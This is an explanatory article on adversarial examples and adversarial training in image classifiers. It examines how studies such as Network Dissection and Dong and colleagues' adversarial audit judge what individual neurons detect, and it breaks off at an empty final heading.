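# How networks trained on adversarial examples differ in their features from networks trained on natural data

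## Adversarial examples and what early studies said neurons detect

An adversarial example is an input, often a photograph, that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong output. The altered photograph usually looks the same as the original to a person. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on new, correctly labelled adversarial examples generated throughout training until it resists many of them.

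Adversarial examples and adversarial training both bear on interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. Between 2013 and 2017, several research groups reported that single neurons in image classifiers detect recognisable things such as lamps, dog faces or buildings. A neuron that detects lamps ought to keep responding when a photograph of a lamp changes imperceptibly, since the lamp is still there. Whether neurons in ordinary networks do so is a separate question from whether adversarial training changes what neurons respond to.

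### Units, layers and representations

An image classifier passes the pixel values of an image through a series of layers and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the output of the previous layer, computes a weighted sum at every position and sets negative sums to zero. The resulting grid is the filter's activation map, and a filter together with its map counts as one unit. Some layers then shrink the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). In the last few layers, each unit has a single activation per image instead of a grid.

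Most of the early studies used AlexNet, a 2012 design, or something close to it. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examined a version whose first layer has 96 units, each with a 55 by 55 map. The fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 units, whose maps measure 6 by 6 after pooling. It is followed by two layers of 4,096 single-valued units each.

The representation of an image at a given layer is the list of all activations the layer produces for it. This list defines a point in a space with one axis per unit. A feature here means a property of the input that the network computes, whether or not it corresponds to a single unit. Zhou and colleagues use "feature" more narrowly, to mean the activations themselves.

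### Two attacks on two pixels

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and found a nearly invisible one for every image they tried. Networks with other designs or other training data also misclassified many of the altered images.

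The search was expensive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, which grows as the network's output gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. The attack uses only the gradient's sign at each pixel and shifts that pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

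An invented two-pixel image of a cat has brightness a = 0.50 and b = 0.50. A classifier computes the score s = 1.10 − a − b and outputs "cat" if s is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The image scores 0.10, so the classifier outputs "cat". Brightening either pixel lowers the score and raises the loss, so the loss gradient has sign +1 for both pixels. With ε = 0.10, the attacked image is (0.60, 0.60), the score is 1.10 − 1.20 = −0.10, and the classifier outputs "dog".

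Two pixels shifted the score by 0.20. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the shift is εmn, which grows with n while ε stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions and photographs have many pixels. The attack works well enough, but later measurements count against this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a natural image and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one.

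Bends are also the reason to take several small steps. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced a repeated version of FGSM, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built on it under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

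At each step, the attack recomputes the gradient at the current point, moves by a small α, and projects (Π) the result back into the allowed set S around the original image. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, projection is clipping. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives a form that returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to the boundary and keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range.

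Now give the toy classifier one hidden unit, so that s = 1.10 − a − b + 3·max(0, b − 0.53). The original image still scores 0.10 and both signs are still +1. But the full FGSM step to (0.60, 0.60) now gives 1.10 − 1.20 + 0.21 = 0.11, and the attack has made the classifier slightly surer of "cat". PGD with α = 0.04 does better:

| Step | Signs for a and b | Point after the step | After clipping | Score |
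|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.10 |
| 1 | +, + | (0.54, 0.54) | (0.54, 0.54) | 0.05 |
| 2 | +, − | (0.58, 0.50) | (0.58, 0.50) | 0.02 |
| 3 | +, + | (0.62, 0.54) | (0.60, 0.54) | −0.01 |

After the first step, b has passed 0.53, the hidden unit has switched on, and the harmful direction for b has reversed. FGSM cannot account for this reversal.

PGD could get stuck at a weak attack when a stronger one exists. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images with nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, but granted that there might be isolated inputs with much higher loss that gradient methods do not find.

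### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum represents the attack, the worst permitted change δ to each image, and the outer minimum represents training against it. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the altered batch. If the inner maximum were exact, a low loss would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the network on those images. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the guarantee depends on the conjecture above.

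Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on an even mix of original and FGSM images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate on FGSM images at 86.2%. So the improvement came from the direction in which the images were altered, rather than from training on altered images in general.

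Against the harder PGD attack, computed with full access to the network under test (a white-box attack), the networks of Mądry and colleagues were over 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Against transfer attacks, made on one network and tried on another, accuracy was over 95% and 64%. "Robust" is therefore a relative term, since the CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the images in the white-box attack. Mądry and colleagues also found that robustness takes a considerably larger network than ordinary accuracy does, so when robust and standard networks differ in size, differences in their features may be partly due to size.

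### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Claims about features and adversarial examples come from three kinds of experiment. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that a standard network (one trained only on natural data) outputs "cat".

A researcher can feed the original and the altered photograph to the same network and compare the activations. The comparison doesn't change the network's weights, so the result concerns the units that ordinary training produced.

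In adversarial training, a researcher trains a second network on altered photographs like this one, with the correct label, "dog". Any difference between its features and those of the standard network is an effect of training. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an early case, describing the weights of their adversarially trained digit classifier as "significantly more localized and interpretable" than those of the ordinary one. Their evidence was a side-by-side picture of the filters, without any measurement.

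A researcher can also train a new network on the altered photographs with the attacker's labels, such as "cat". To a person, every label in this training set looks wrong. If the network still does well on ordinary photographs, the tiny alterations must have carried real information about the classes, in what are now called non-robust features.

The last two both involve "training on adversarial examples", but with correct labels the network has to ignore the alteration, while with the attacker's labels only the alteration explains the label. A finding that units in standard networks misfire on attacked images is compatible with almost any result about what robust networks learn.

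### Judging a unit by its favourite images

The basic method in the early studies of neurons was to run many photographs through a trained network, pick out the ones a unit responded to most strongly, and look for what they had in common. These studies used none of the comparisons described above.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined what units detect in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For each unit, they took the nine strongest responses on held-out photographs. To find which pixels had caused each response, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network backwards, undoing the pooling, rectification and filtering layer by layer down to the pixels. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer unit seemed unrelated until the reconstructions picked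 out the grass in the background of each.

Zeiler and Fergus claimed that the features form a hierarchy, in which second-layer units respond to corners and colour edges, third-layer units to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer units to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer units to whole objects such as keyboards. To check their reconstructions, they slid a grey square over test images and found that a unit's response dropped when the square covered the region highlighted in the reconstruction. This is decent evidence that the reconstructions show what drove the response on those images. The evidence for the hierarchy comes from looking at a random sample of units, and Zeiler and Fergus did not report how many units fit the description.

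Zhou and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with one of the same design trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The second network's training data did not mark where objects were. For each unit, paid online workers looked at the 60 image regions that activated it most, named their common theme and marked the regions that did not fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, the theme fit more than 75% of the regions. In the pooled fifth layer of the place network, 15 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each responding to a particular appearance of its object. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects.

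They also had some evidence that the objects mattered to the output. When they removed as much as they could from photographs of bedrooms while the network still classified them as bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases. The number of units that detected each object also correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54).

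Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, objected to inferring what a unit detects from the few images that activate it most strongly. Even if the top ten images all show cats, the unit may not respond to thousands of other cats. A true cat detector, which they called a "grandmother cell", a term from neuroscience, should fire on all cats and nothing else. They scored each of the 256 fifth-layer units of a network trained on ImageNet as a stand-alone classifier for 20 object classes, and found convincing detectors for only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats.

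They then measured how many units it takes to recognize a class. They trained a linear classifier on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and retrained using only the highest-ranked ones. Reaching 90% of the full performance took 15 units for people, 20 for cats, 100 each for cows and sofas, and about 30 to 40 for most classes. They concluded that the layer holds a distributed code, in which several units have to fire together to indicate the class.

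This conflicts with the object detectors of Zhou and colleagues less than it seems to. Their fifteen building units had different specialities, so the network already represented buildings with several units. The networks also differed in their tasks. Scenes are made of objects, so object detectors are useful to a network that classifies scenes in a way they may not be to one trained to name objects. Zhou and colleagues also partly answered the objection by scoring their units on a fully annotated set of scenes, where many, though not all, marked out their object well.

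Szegedy and colleagues had raised a more radical doubt in the paper that named adversarial examples. They picked the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then the images that most strongly activated a random combination of units, which is a random direction in the layer's space. The two sets looked equally coherent, though they judged this by eye from short rows of images. If the finding holds, individual units have no special status, and a "lamp unit" is one arbitrary direction among countless others that would look just as meaningful.

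### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) aimed to score units instead of judging them by eye. Its method treats each unit as if it were a program for marking out one concept in an image, and measures how well the unit does this.

Network Dissection starts with a labelled image set called Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled", which merges five existing collections. The labels cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, reports a total of 1,197 concepts. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can carry several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

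1. Pass every Broden image through the trained network, with its weights frozen, and record the activation map of each unit k.
2. Find the threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label mask, and mark the pixels where it reaches T_k. Call the marked region M_k(x).
4. For each concept c with labelled region L_c(x), compute the overlap score, known as intersection over union, summed over the images that carry labels of c's category:

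$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that had at least one detector.

The 0.04 threshold is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 200 pixels are in both. The union is 3,800 pixels and the score is about 0.053, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, even though four fifths of what it marks is not lamp and it misses more than nine tenths of the lamp pixels. Bau and colleagues say that changing the threshold changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. The count is therefore a reasonable way to compare networks, but passing the threshold is weak evidence that any one unit "detects lamps". The best units score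 far higher, over 0.25 for buses and aeroplanes in some of the deeper networks.

People agreed moderately well with the automatic labels. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to classify places, raters found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human-written ones, partly because Broden has few labels for simple visual patterns. A unit that responds to something Broden has no label for scores as uninterpretable, no matter how consistently it responds.

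Bau and colleagues used the score to test the claim about random directions. They randomly rotated the 256-dimensional space of the fifth layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In the longer study, Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers on rotated and unrotated versions of a similar network and got nearly the same accuracy, 51.7% and 51.9%. Individual units therefore line up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions do, but a network's accuracy can't be used to tell whether its units will.

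The longer study also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, a random mixture's favourite images looked highly consistent even though the mixture's overlap score across all of Broden was lower than the best single unit's. Agrawal and colleagues raised the same objection, and it weakens every conclusion drawn from favourite images alone.

Adding batch normalisation, a routine technique that rescales activations during training, markedly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%. Detector counts can therefore differ between training methods for reasons that have little to do with what the networks can recognise.

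All of these studies probed their networks with natural images. Zeiler and Fergus used held-out ImageNet photographs, Agrawal and colleagues used standard sets of objects and scenes, Zhou and colleagues used about 200,000 photographs of objects and places, and Bau and colleagues used the Broden dataset. Some covered up parts of images, but none chose the alterations to mislead the network. Even Szegedy and colleagues, who had adversarial examples available, ran their unit analysis on unaltered images, and conceded that such an analysis "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain".

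This restriction makes it hard to tell what a unit responds to. In ordinary photographs, the lamp, the small-scale patterns that tend to come with lamps, and the network's output nearly always occur together, so a unit could track any of them and get the same label from Network Dissection. An adversarial example separates them by changing the output while the lamp stays in view. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested ImageNet networks this way in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* and disputed both the object-detector and distributed-code accounts.

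## Testing ImageNet neurons with 500,000 adversarial images

Dong and colleagues tested two possible explanations of why a network misclassifies an adversarial image. The units in its late layers may still respond to the right objects and parts, but not distinctly enough to produce the right class. In that case, a unit that detects bird heads in ordinary photographs would still detect them in attacked ones. Or the attack may stop those units from responding to what is in the picture, so that the label "bird head" would be accurate only for unaltered images. The researchers attacked three standard ImageNet networks and looked at which of the attacked images each unit responded to most.

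### Attacking three networks at once

The networks were AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the last two being deeper designs from 2014 and 2015. An adversarial image made against one network may not fool another, so Dong and colleagues searched for changes that fooled all three together. Given a photograph x and a wrong class y*, an optimiser looked for the altered image x* that minimised

$$\lambda \cdot d(x, x^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \ell(y^*, f_i(x^*))$$

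The first term is the distance between the two images, which keeps the change small. The second sums a loss over the three networks f_i, which is higher when a network gives the attacker's class less probability. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Unlike PGD, this attack penalises larger changes without setting a fixed limit on their size.

They ran the attack on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. For each photograph they targeted the ten classes with the lowest average probability, which gave 500,000 adversarial images. Such remote targets help show whether a unit follows the content of the picture or the network's output. A unit that responds to cats may fit both when the network mistakes a tabby cat for a tiger cat, but it can hardly fit both when an attack makes the network label the cat a school bus.

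The attack nearly always worked. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 0.3% for AlexNet, from 68.2% to 0.3% for VGG-16 and from 66.4% to 0.02% for ResNet-18. But ResNet-18 still ranked the true class among its five most probable for about 20% of the attacked images, so its output reflected some of their real content.

### A bird-head unit that misses birds

For each unit, Dong and colleagues took the 1% of natural images that activated it most (500 images) and, separately, the top 1% of adversarial images (5,000). To find which part of an image caused the response, they covered an 11 by 11 pixel patch, recorded how much the unit's activation changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions. Zhou and colleagues had introduced this method, which produces a discrepancy map.

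The main example is unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16. In the natural images that activate it most, the highlighted regions are bird heads. The adversarial images that activate it most show all sorts of objects, and the network misclassifies most of them as birds. Adversarial photographs of real birds, which the network assigns to other classes, do not activate the unit strongly. AlexNet and ResNet-18 have similar units.

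These pictures cover only a few units, and the images were selected by rank. Every unit has a top 5,000 adversarial images, even if it barely responds to any of them. Dong and colleagues describe the activations as high but don't give their levels alongside those for natural images. Still, the ranking does show that, among attacked images, the class the attacker targeted predicts the unit's response better than the object in the picture does.

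### Scoring every unit

To go beyond examples, Dong and colleagues needed a number for how specific a unit's preferences are. They took the unit's top natural images and wrote p_j for the fraction that carry class label j. They then measured how similar any two classes are by their distance d in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning:

$$c_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad LC = p^T C p = \sum_{i,j} p_i \, c_{ij} \, p_j$$

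LC stands for the "level and consistency" of what the unit detects. It is high when the unit's top images come from a few closely related classes. Entropy, the more common measure of spread, is the same whether the images are split evenly between two breeds of dog or between a dog and a cat, while LC is higher for the two breeds.

Five volunteers each compared 2,000 pairs of VGG-16 units. They saw nine top images for each unit and chose the unit that more consistently represented a higher-level concept. Their choices agreed with LC between 84% and 89% of the time. In one pair, a bird unit had an LC of 0.17 and a unit for yellow objects had an LC of 0.05.

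The agreement is good, but LC is biased mostly toward units that respond to very few classes. With σ set to 1, as in the experiments, two classes at distance 2 have a similarity of 0.135, and two at distance 4 have a similarity of only 0.0003. A unit that responded equally to a hundred breeds of dog could therefore score low, even if it were an excellent dog detector.

Each adversarial image has two classes, the one it shows and the one the attacker chose. For a unit's top adversarial images, q is the distribution of the original classes and q̃ the distribution of the target classes. Two cosine similarities compare them with p:

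$$CS_1 = \frac{p^T C q}{\sqrt{p^T C p}\,\sqrt{q^T C q}}, \qquad CS_2 = \frac{p^T C \tilde q}{\sqrt{p^T C p}\,\sqrt{\tilde q^T C \tilde q}}$$

CS1 is high if the unit's top adversarial images show the same kinds of thing as its top natural images. CS2 is high if the classes the attacker was aiming for match the top natural images instead.

In a hypothetical example with three classes, tabby cat and Persian cat are at tree distance 2, and van is far from both. The natural images that most activate one unit all show cats, while the adversarial images that most activate it all show vans that the attacker has altered so that the network classifies them as cats.

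| | Tabby cat | Persian cat | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images (p) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Adversarial images, original class (q) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversarial images, target class (q̃) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The similarity of the two cats is exp(−2) = 0.135, and that of a van to either is practically zero. Every term in the numerator of CS1 pairs a cat with a van, so CS1 is near 0. For CS2:

- The numerator is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.135 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.568.
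- pᵀCp, which is also the unit's LC, is 0.36 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.24 × 0.135 = 0.585.
- q̃ᵀCq̃ is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.135 = 0.568.
- CS2 is 0.568 / √(0.585 × 0.568) = 0.99.

This invented unit is a cat detector on natural images, but on adversarial images its response follows the attacker's label.

Dong and colleagues computed both similarities for the units in all convolutional layers of the three networks and averaged them over units with similar LC. As LC rises, CS1 falls and CS2 rises. The more specific a unit's preferences look on natural images, the less its response to adversarial images is related to what those images show.

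They also remark that CS1 and CS2 can't both be high, because the attack makes the original and target classes so different. That is true of a single image but not of a set. Suppose half of a unit's top adversarial images are birds attacked into a hundred unrelated classes, and the other half come from a hundred unrelated classes and were attacked into birds. If the unit's top natural images are all birds, CS1 and CS2 are both above 0.99, because a thin spread over many classes barely lowers cosine similarity. If anything, this strengthens their case, because it makes the fall in CS1 a separate finding rather than a simple consequence of the rise in CS2. A unit could have responded both to birds and to images attacked into birds, and kept a high CS1.

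The plot pools all layers, which is a weakness. Units for colours and textures are mostly in early layers and units for objects in late ones, so LC rises with depth. The trend could mean that object units are especially easy to mislead, or only that units near the output are.

### Distances between whole representations

A code spread over many units might survive an attack even if single units do not. To check this, Dong and colleagues took φ(x), the representation of an image in the last convolutional layer, and compared average distances:

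$$r_1 = \frac{\text{distance from } \phi(x^*) \text{ to the original class}}{\text{distance within the original class}}$$

$$r_2 = \frac{\text{distance from } \phi(x^*) \text{ to the target class}}{\text{distance between the two classes}}$$

Each "distance" is the Euclidean distance averaged over pairs of images, and the classes consist of natural photographs. Unaltered photographs of the original class would average 1 on both ratios.

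| Network | Average r1 | Average r2 | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.817 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.847 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.926 |

In VGG-16, an attacked image is 26% further from its own class than a typical member is, and 27% closer to the attacker's target class. By this measure, AlexNet's attacked images barely move away from their own class.

Because the ratios have different denominators, they don't show whether an attacked image ends up closer to its original class or to the target class. For example, if photographs within the original class are 10 units apart on average, VGG-16's ratios put the attacked image 12.6 units from that class. If the two classes are 14 units apart, the image is 10.2 units from the target class, so it is closer to the target. If they are 18 units apart, it is 13.1 units from the target class, so it is still closer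 to its original class. The attack targeted the least likely classes, so the distances between classes were probably large.

The last column of the table comes from an attempt to detect attacked images. Dong and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the representations of each class in the training set, then checked how probable an image's representation was under the class that the network had predicted. The AUC is the chance that a random adversarial image is less probable than a random natural one, with 0.5 for guessing. An AUC of 0.926 means that an image of a van altered to be classified as a cat rarely has the representation of an ordinary cat. The attack changes the representation enough to change the output, but the result is usually unlike a natural image of either class. The attack was not designed to evade this check, so we can infer little from the AUCs about how well the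 check would detect an attacker who knows about it.

### The two conclusions and the claims they contradict

Dong and colleagues concluded that units do not truly detect objects or parts, and respond to them only as "recurrent discriminative patches", bits of image that keep turning up and help to tell classes apart. They present this as contradicting Zhou and colleagues' work on object detectors, Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection study, and *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016). They also concluded, contrary to Agrawal and colleagues, that representations are not "robust distributed codes" of visual concepts.

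Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues are an odd choice of opponent for the audit, because their conclusion is much closer to the audit's than to the view it disputes. They tested whether the units of an AlexNet, retrained to locate objects, respond to parts such as wheels and legs. Even after they combined units and corrected the position and size of the detected regions, they found reasonable detectors for only 34 of 105 labelled parts. When people looked at each unit's top images for a given class of object, they judged that on average 7% of units responded to a part. That figure rose to 40% among the roughly nine units per class that contributed most to recognition. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also considered, before the audit did, that units might respond to parts merely as patches that recur and help to distinguish classes. They concluded that some units detect parts, often weakly, and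 that the useful units do so more often.

The dispute with Zhou and colleagues is more substantial, but it is less direct because their best evidence for object detectors came from a network trained to classify places, while the audit covered only networks trained on ImageNet.

Agrawal and colleagues made no claim about how the distributed code responds to attacks. A code can be both spread over several units and fragile, so large values of r1 don't contradict their claim. Dong and colleagues added the word "robust" to it.

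There is also a problem with the "patches" in the first conclusion. If unit 147 responded to a visible patch, such as the outline of a beak, it should still respond to attacked birds, because the beak looks the same. The images that do activate it after an attack have no visible patch in common, and Dong and colleagues observe that units "tend to detect nothing in common" in adversarial images. The evidence fits better with units that respond to whatever makes the network more likely to predict "bird", including patterns too faint for people to see.

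### Does a changed class force the units to change?

One objection to the audit is that its result was inevitable. The attack doesn't change the weights, and the class scores depend on the image only through the last convolutional layer, so an attack that changes the output must change that layer's activations. This means r1 and r2 partly measure the attack's success.

This is true of the layer as a whole, but not of any particular unit. ResNet-18 averages each of its 512 last-layer maps and computes a class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Suppose an attacker needs to raise the "bird" score by 10. If the bird-head unit has a weight of 1, raising that unit's average by 10 would be enough. But if the weights average 0.1 in size, the attacker could instead shift each of the 512 averages by about 0.2 in whichever direction raises the score, and the bird-head unit would barely change.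 Both changes raise the score by the same amount, so arithmetic alone can't predict which will happen.

*Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks and the human brain* (2018) compared AlexNet's activations with brain scans of people looking at the same ordinary and adversarial images. In the brain's early visual areas, responses to the two kinds of image were largely as similar as the images looked. In every intermediate layer of AlexNet, the responses to adversarial images were inconsistent with the network's outputs.

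Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, studied which units an attack affects. They used PGD to make adversarial versions of the Broden images, then ran the original and adversarial images through ResNet-152, a much deeper network than ResNet-18. For each unit, they measured how much the region it marks in the image changed under attack, and called this the unit's sensitivity. They then compared the overlap scores of the most sensitive units with those of randomly chosen units from the same layer. In most of their tests, the sensitive units had significantly higher scores, and the connection was stronger in deep layers. So the units that look most meaningful in Network Dissection also tend to be the ones that attacks disturb.

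The changes in the units also match the change in classification. An attack that made the network classify a photograph of a table lamp as a couch caused lamp units in the last layer to mark less of the image and sofa units to mark more. Another attack, which changed the classification from airliner to seashore, suppressed aeroplane units and promoted beach units. A unit for blue in an early layer changed little, which is consistent with both sky and sea being blue.

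They found a similar split within the alteration itself by removing it from one small square of the image at a time and recording how much the true class's score recovered and how much the target's dropped. In some squares the alteration mainly lowered the true class's score, in some it mainly raised the target's, and in others it did both. An attack restricted to the region most important to the true class needed a much larger change, because much of the original attack's effect had come from raising the target's score elsewhere in the image.

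If the attack worked by nudging every unit slightly, switching off a few of them would make little difference. Xu and colleagues switched off ten sensitive, interpretable units in the last layer, which has 2,048:

| Units switched off | Accuracy on natural images | Under 10 PGD steps | Under 100 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| Ten at random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
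| Ten sensitive and interpretable | 75.9% | 60.1% | 33.6% |

They call this result preliminary and don't specify whether they recomputed the attack after switching the units off. An attack made for the intact network would naturally do worse without the units it relied on. Even so, its reliance on so few units suggests that the effect was concentrated. The objection is therefore right about r1 and r2 but doesn't refute the unit-level result. Some change in the layer was inevitable, but the attack didn't have to work through units with recognisable meanings, and it seems that it often does.

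### Which images a label is meant to cover

Despite these results, a unit could still be called a bird detector if the term only describes its response to ordinary photographs. Similarly, we still call a device a smoke alarm even if aerosol spray can set it off. Bau and colleagues defined a detector by its overlap with labels on a fixed set of natural images, so unit 147's behaviour on attacked images doesn't affect that overlap.

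Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where neurons tend to prefer certain categories. They couldn't compute gradients through a brain, so over six days they trained a network to predict the neurons' responses, attacked the network, showed the monkey the resulting images, and used the new recordings to improve the predictions.

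For each recording site, the researchers found the ImageNet categories that produced the strongest and weakest responses, then altered images from the weakest category. With fairly small changes, these images produced as strong a response as images from the strongest category. With changes of size 10, on a scale where turning one black pixel white has size 1.73, they produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the strongest categories. The altered images usually didn't look like the strongest category.

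Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times more sensitive than the monkey's neurons to changes of the same size, so the problem is worse in standard networks, but the neurons have it too. If a successful attack shows that a unit never detected birds, many neurons described as face or hand cells may not detect faces or hands either. Guo and colleagues more or less accept this, and conclude that a neuron's category preference is not "locally stable" and that terms like "object detector" are inadequate.

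In a shorter version of their paper from 2019, Dong and colleagues gave up some ground. They now write that on real images a neuron "admittedly detects a semantic meaningful concept". Their complaint is instead its ambiguity, by which they mean that the neuron fires for various unrelated concepts once all possible images count. They call the images that expose this "singular points", and a neuron is consistent if such images are hard to find. The definition for a neuron n and a concept c is

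$$consis(n, c) = \Pr(x \text{ contains } c \mid x \text{ activates } n)$$

They collect these values for all classes into a vector and combine them with the same formula as LC.

This is a better claim than the one from 2017, since it allows a unit to detect birds in photographs and still fire for other things. But the probability depends on how common each kind of image is, and no one knows the right proportions for "all possible images". If a unit fires for 1,000 natural images and 900 of them contain birds, its consistency for birds is 0.9. Adding 1,000 adversarial images that activate the unit but contain no birds lowers the figure to 0.45. Adding a million such images lowers it to nearly zero, although the unit hasn't changed.

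The more useful figures keep the two kinds of image apart. On adversarial images alone, the average consistency of last-layer units was lower than the overall figure by 28% in AlexNet, 37% in VGG-16 and 49% in ResNet-18. They also ran Network Dissection on natural and attacked versions of the Broden images. The shares of units that matched an object or a texture were as follows:

| Network | Objects, natural | Objects, attacked | Textures, natural | Textures, attacked |
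|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a single layer, presumably the last convolutional one, with 256 units in AlexNet and 512 in the other networks. This comparison therefore avoids the mixing of layers that affected the 2017 plot. Losses were greatest among object units in all three networks. But VGG-16 also lost about three quarters of its texture units and ResNet-18 about two thirds, which suggests that closeness to the output accounts for a good part of the effect.

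Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, attacked the units' labels directly, whereas the attacks in all of the network experiments above targeted the output and changed the units as a side effect. They altered some of the images used for labelling to lower a unit's activation wherever its current concept appears and raise it wherever some other concept appears, then ran the labelling method again. For one unit in VGG-16, altering 4% of the Broden images by at most 3/255 of the brightness range per pixel changed the Network Dissection label from "bus" to "bed". In the higher layers of the networks they tested, they could change the labels of more than 80% of units by altering fewer than 10% of the images. The attack always changed labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials, while labels for colours and textures were more resistant.

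This shows that an attacker can change a unit's label without targeting the network's output, but not that the output stayed correct. Srivastava and colleagues report that a similar attack on the bus unit, against a different labelling method, lowered accuracy on the whole image set by less than 2 percentage points. But the attack altered only about 800 of the 36,500 images, so accuracy could have fallen by at most about 2.2 points even if the network had misclassified all of them.

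They also tested random noise instead of an attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changed the Network Dissection labels of about 6% of units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. With MILAN, which writes a short description of each unit, the figure was about 28%. Changes like these may reflect weak labels more than fragile units, since a tiny disturbance can change which concept scores highest when a unit's top two are nearly tied.

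*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tries to measure that uncertainty. It repeatedly resamples the images used for labelling and gives each neuron a set of possible concepts, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the true one. This should expose labels that depend on which images happened to be sampled. But the resampled images are all ordinary photographs, so a label can pass this test and still fail on adversarial images, as unit 147's did.

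## Training on mislabelled adversarial examples

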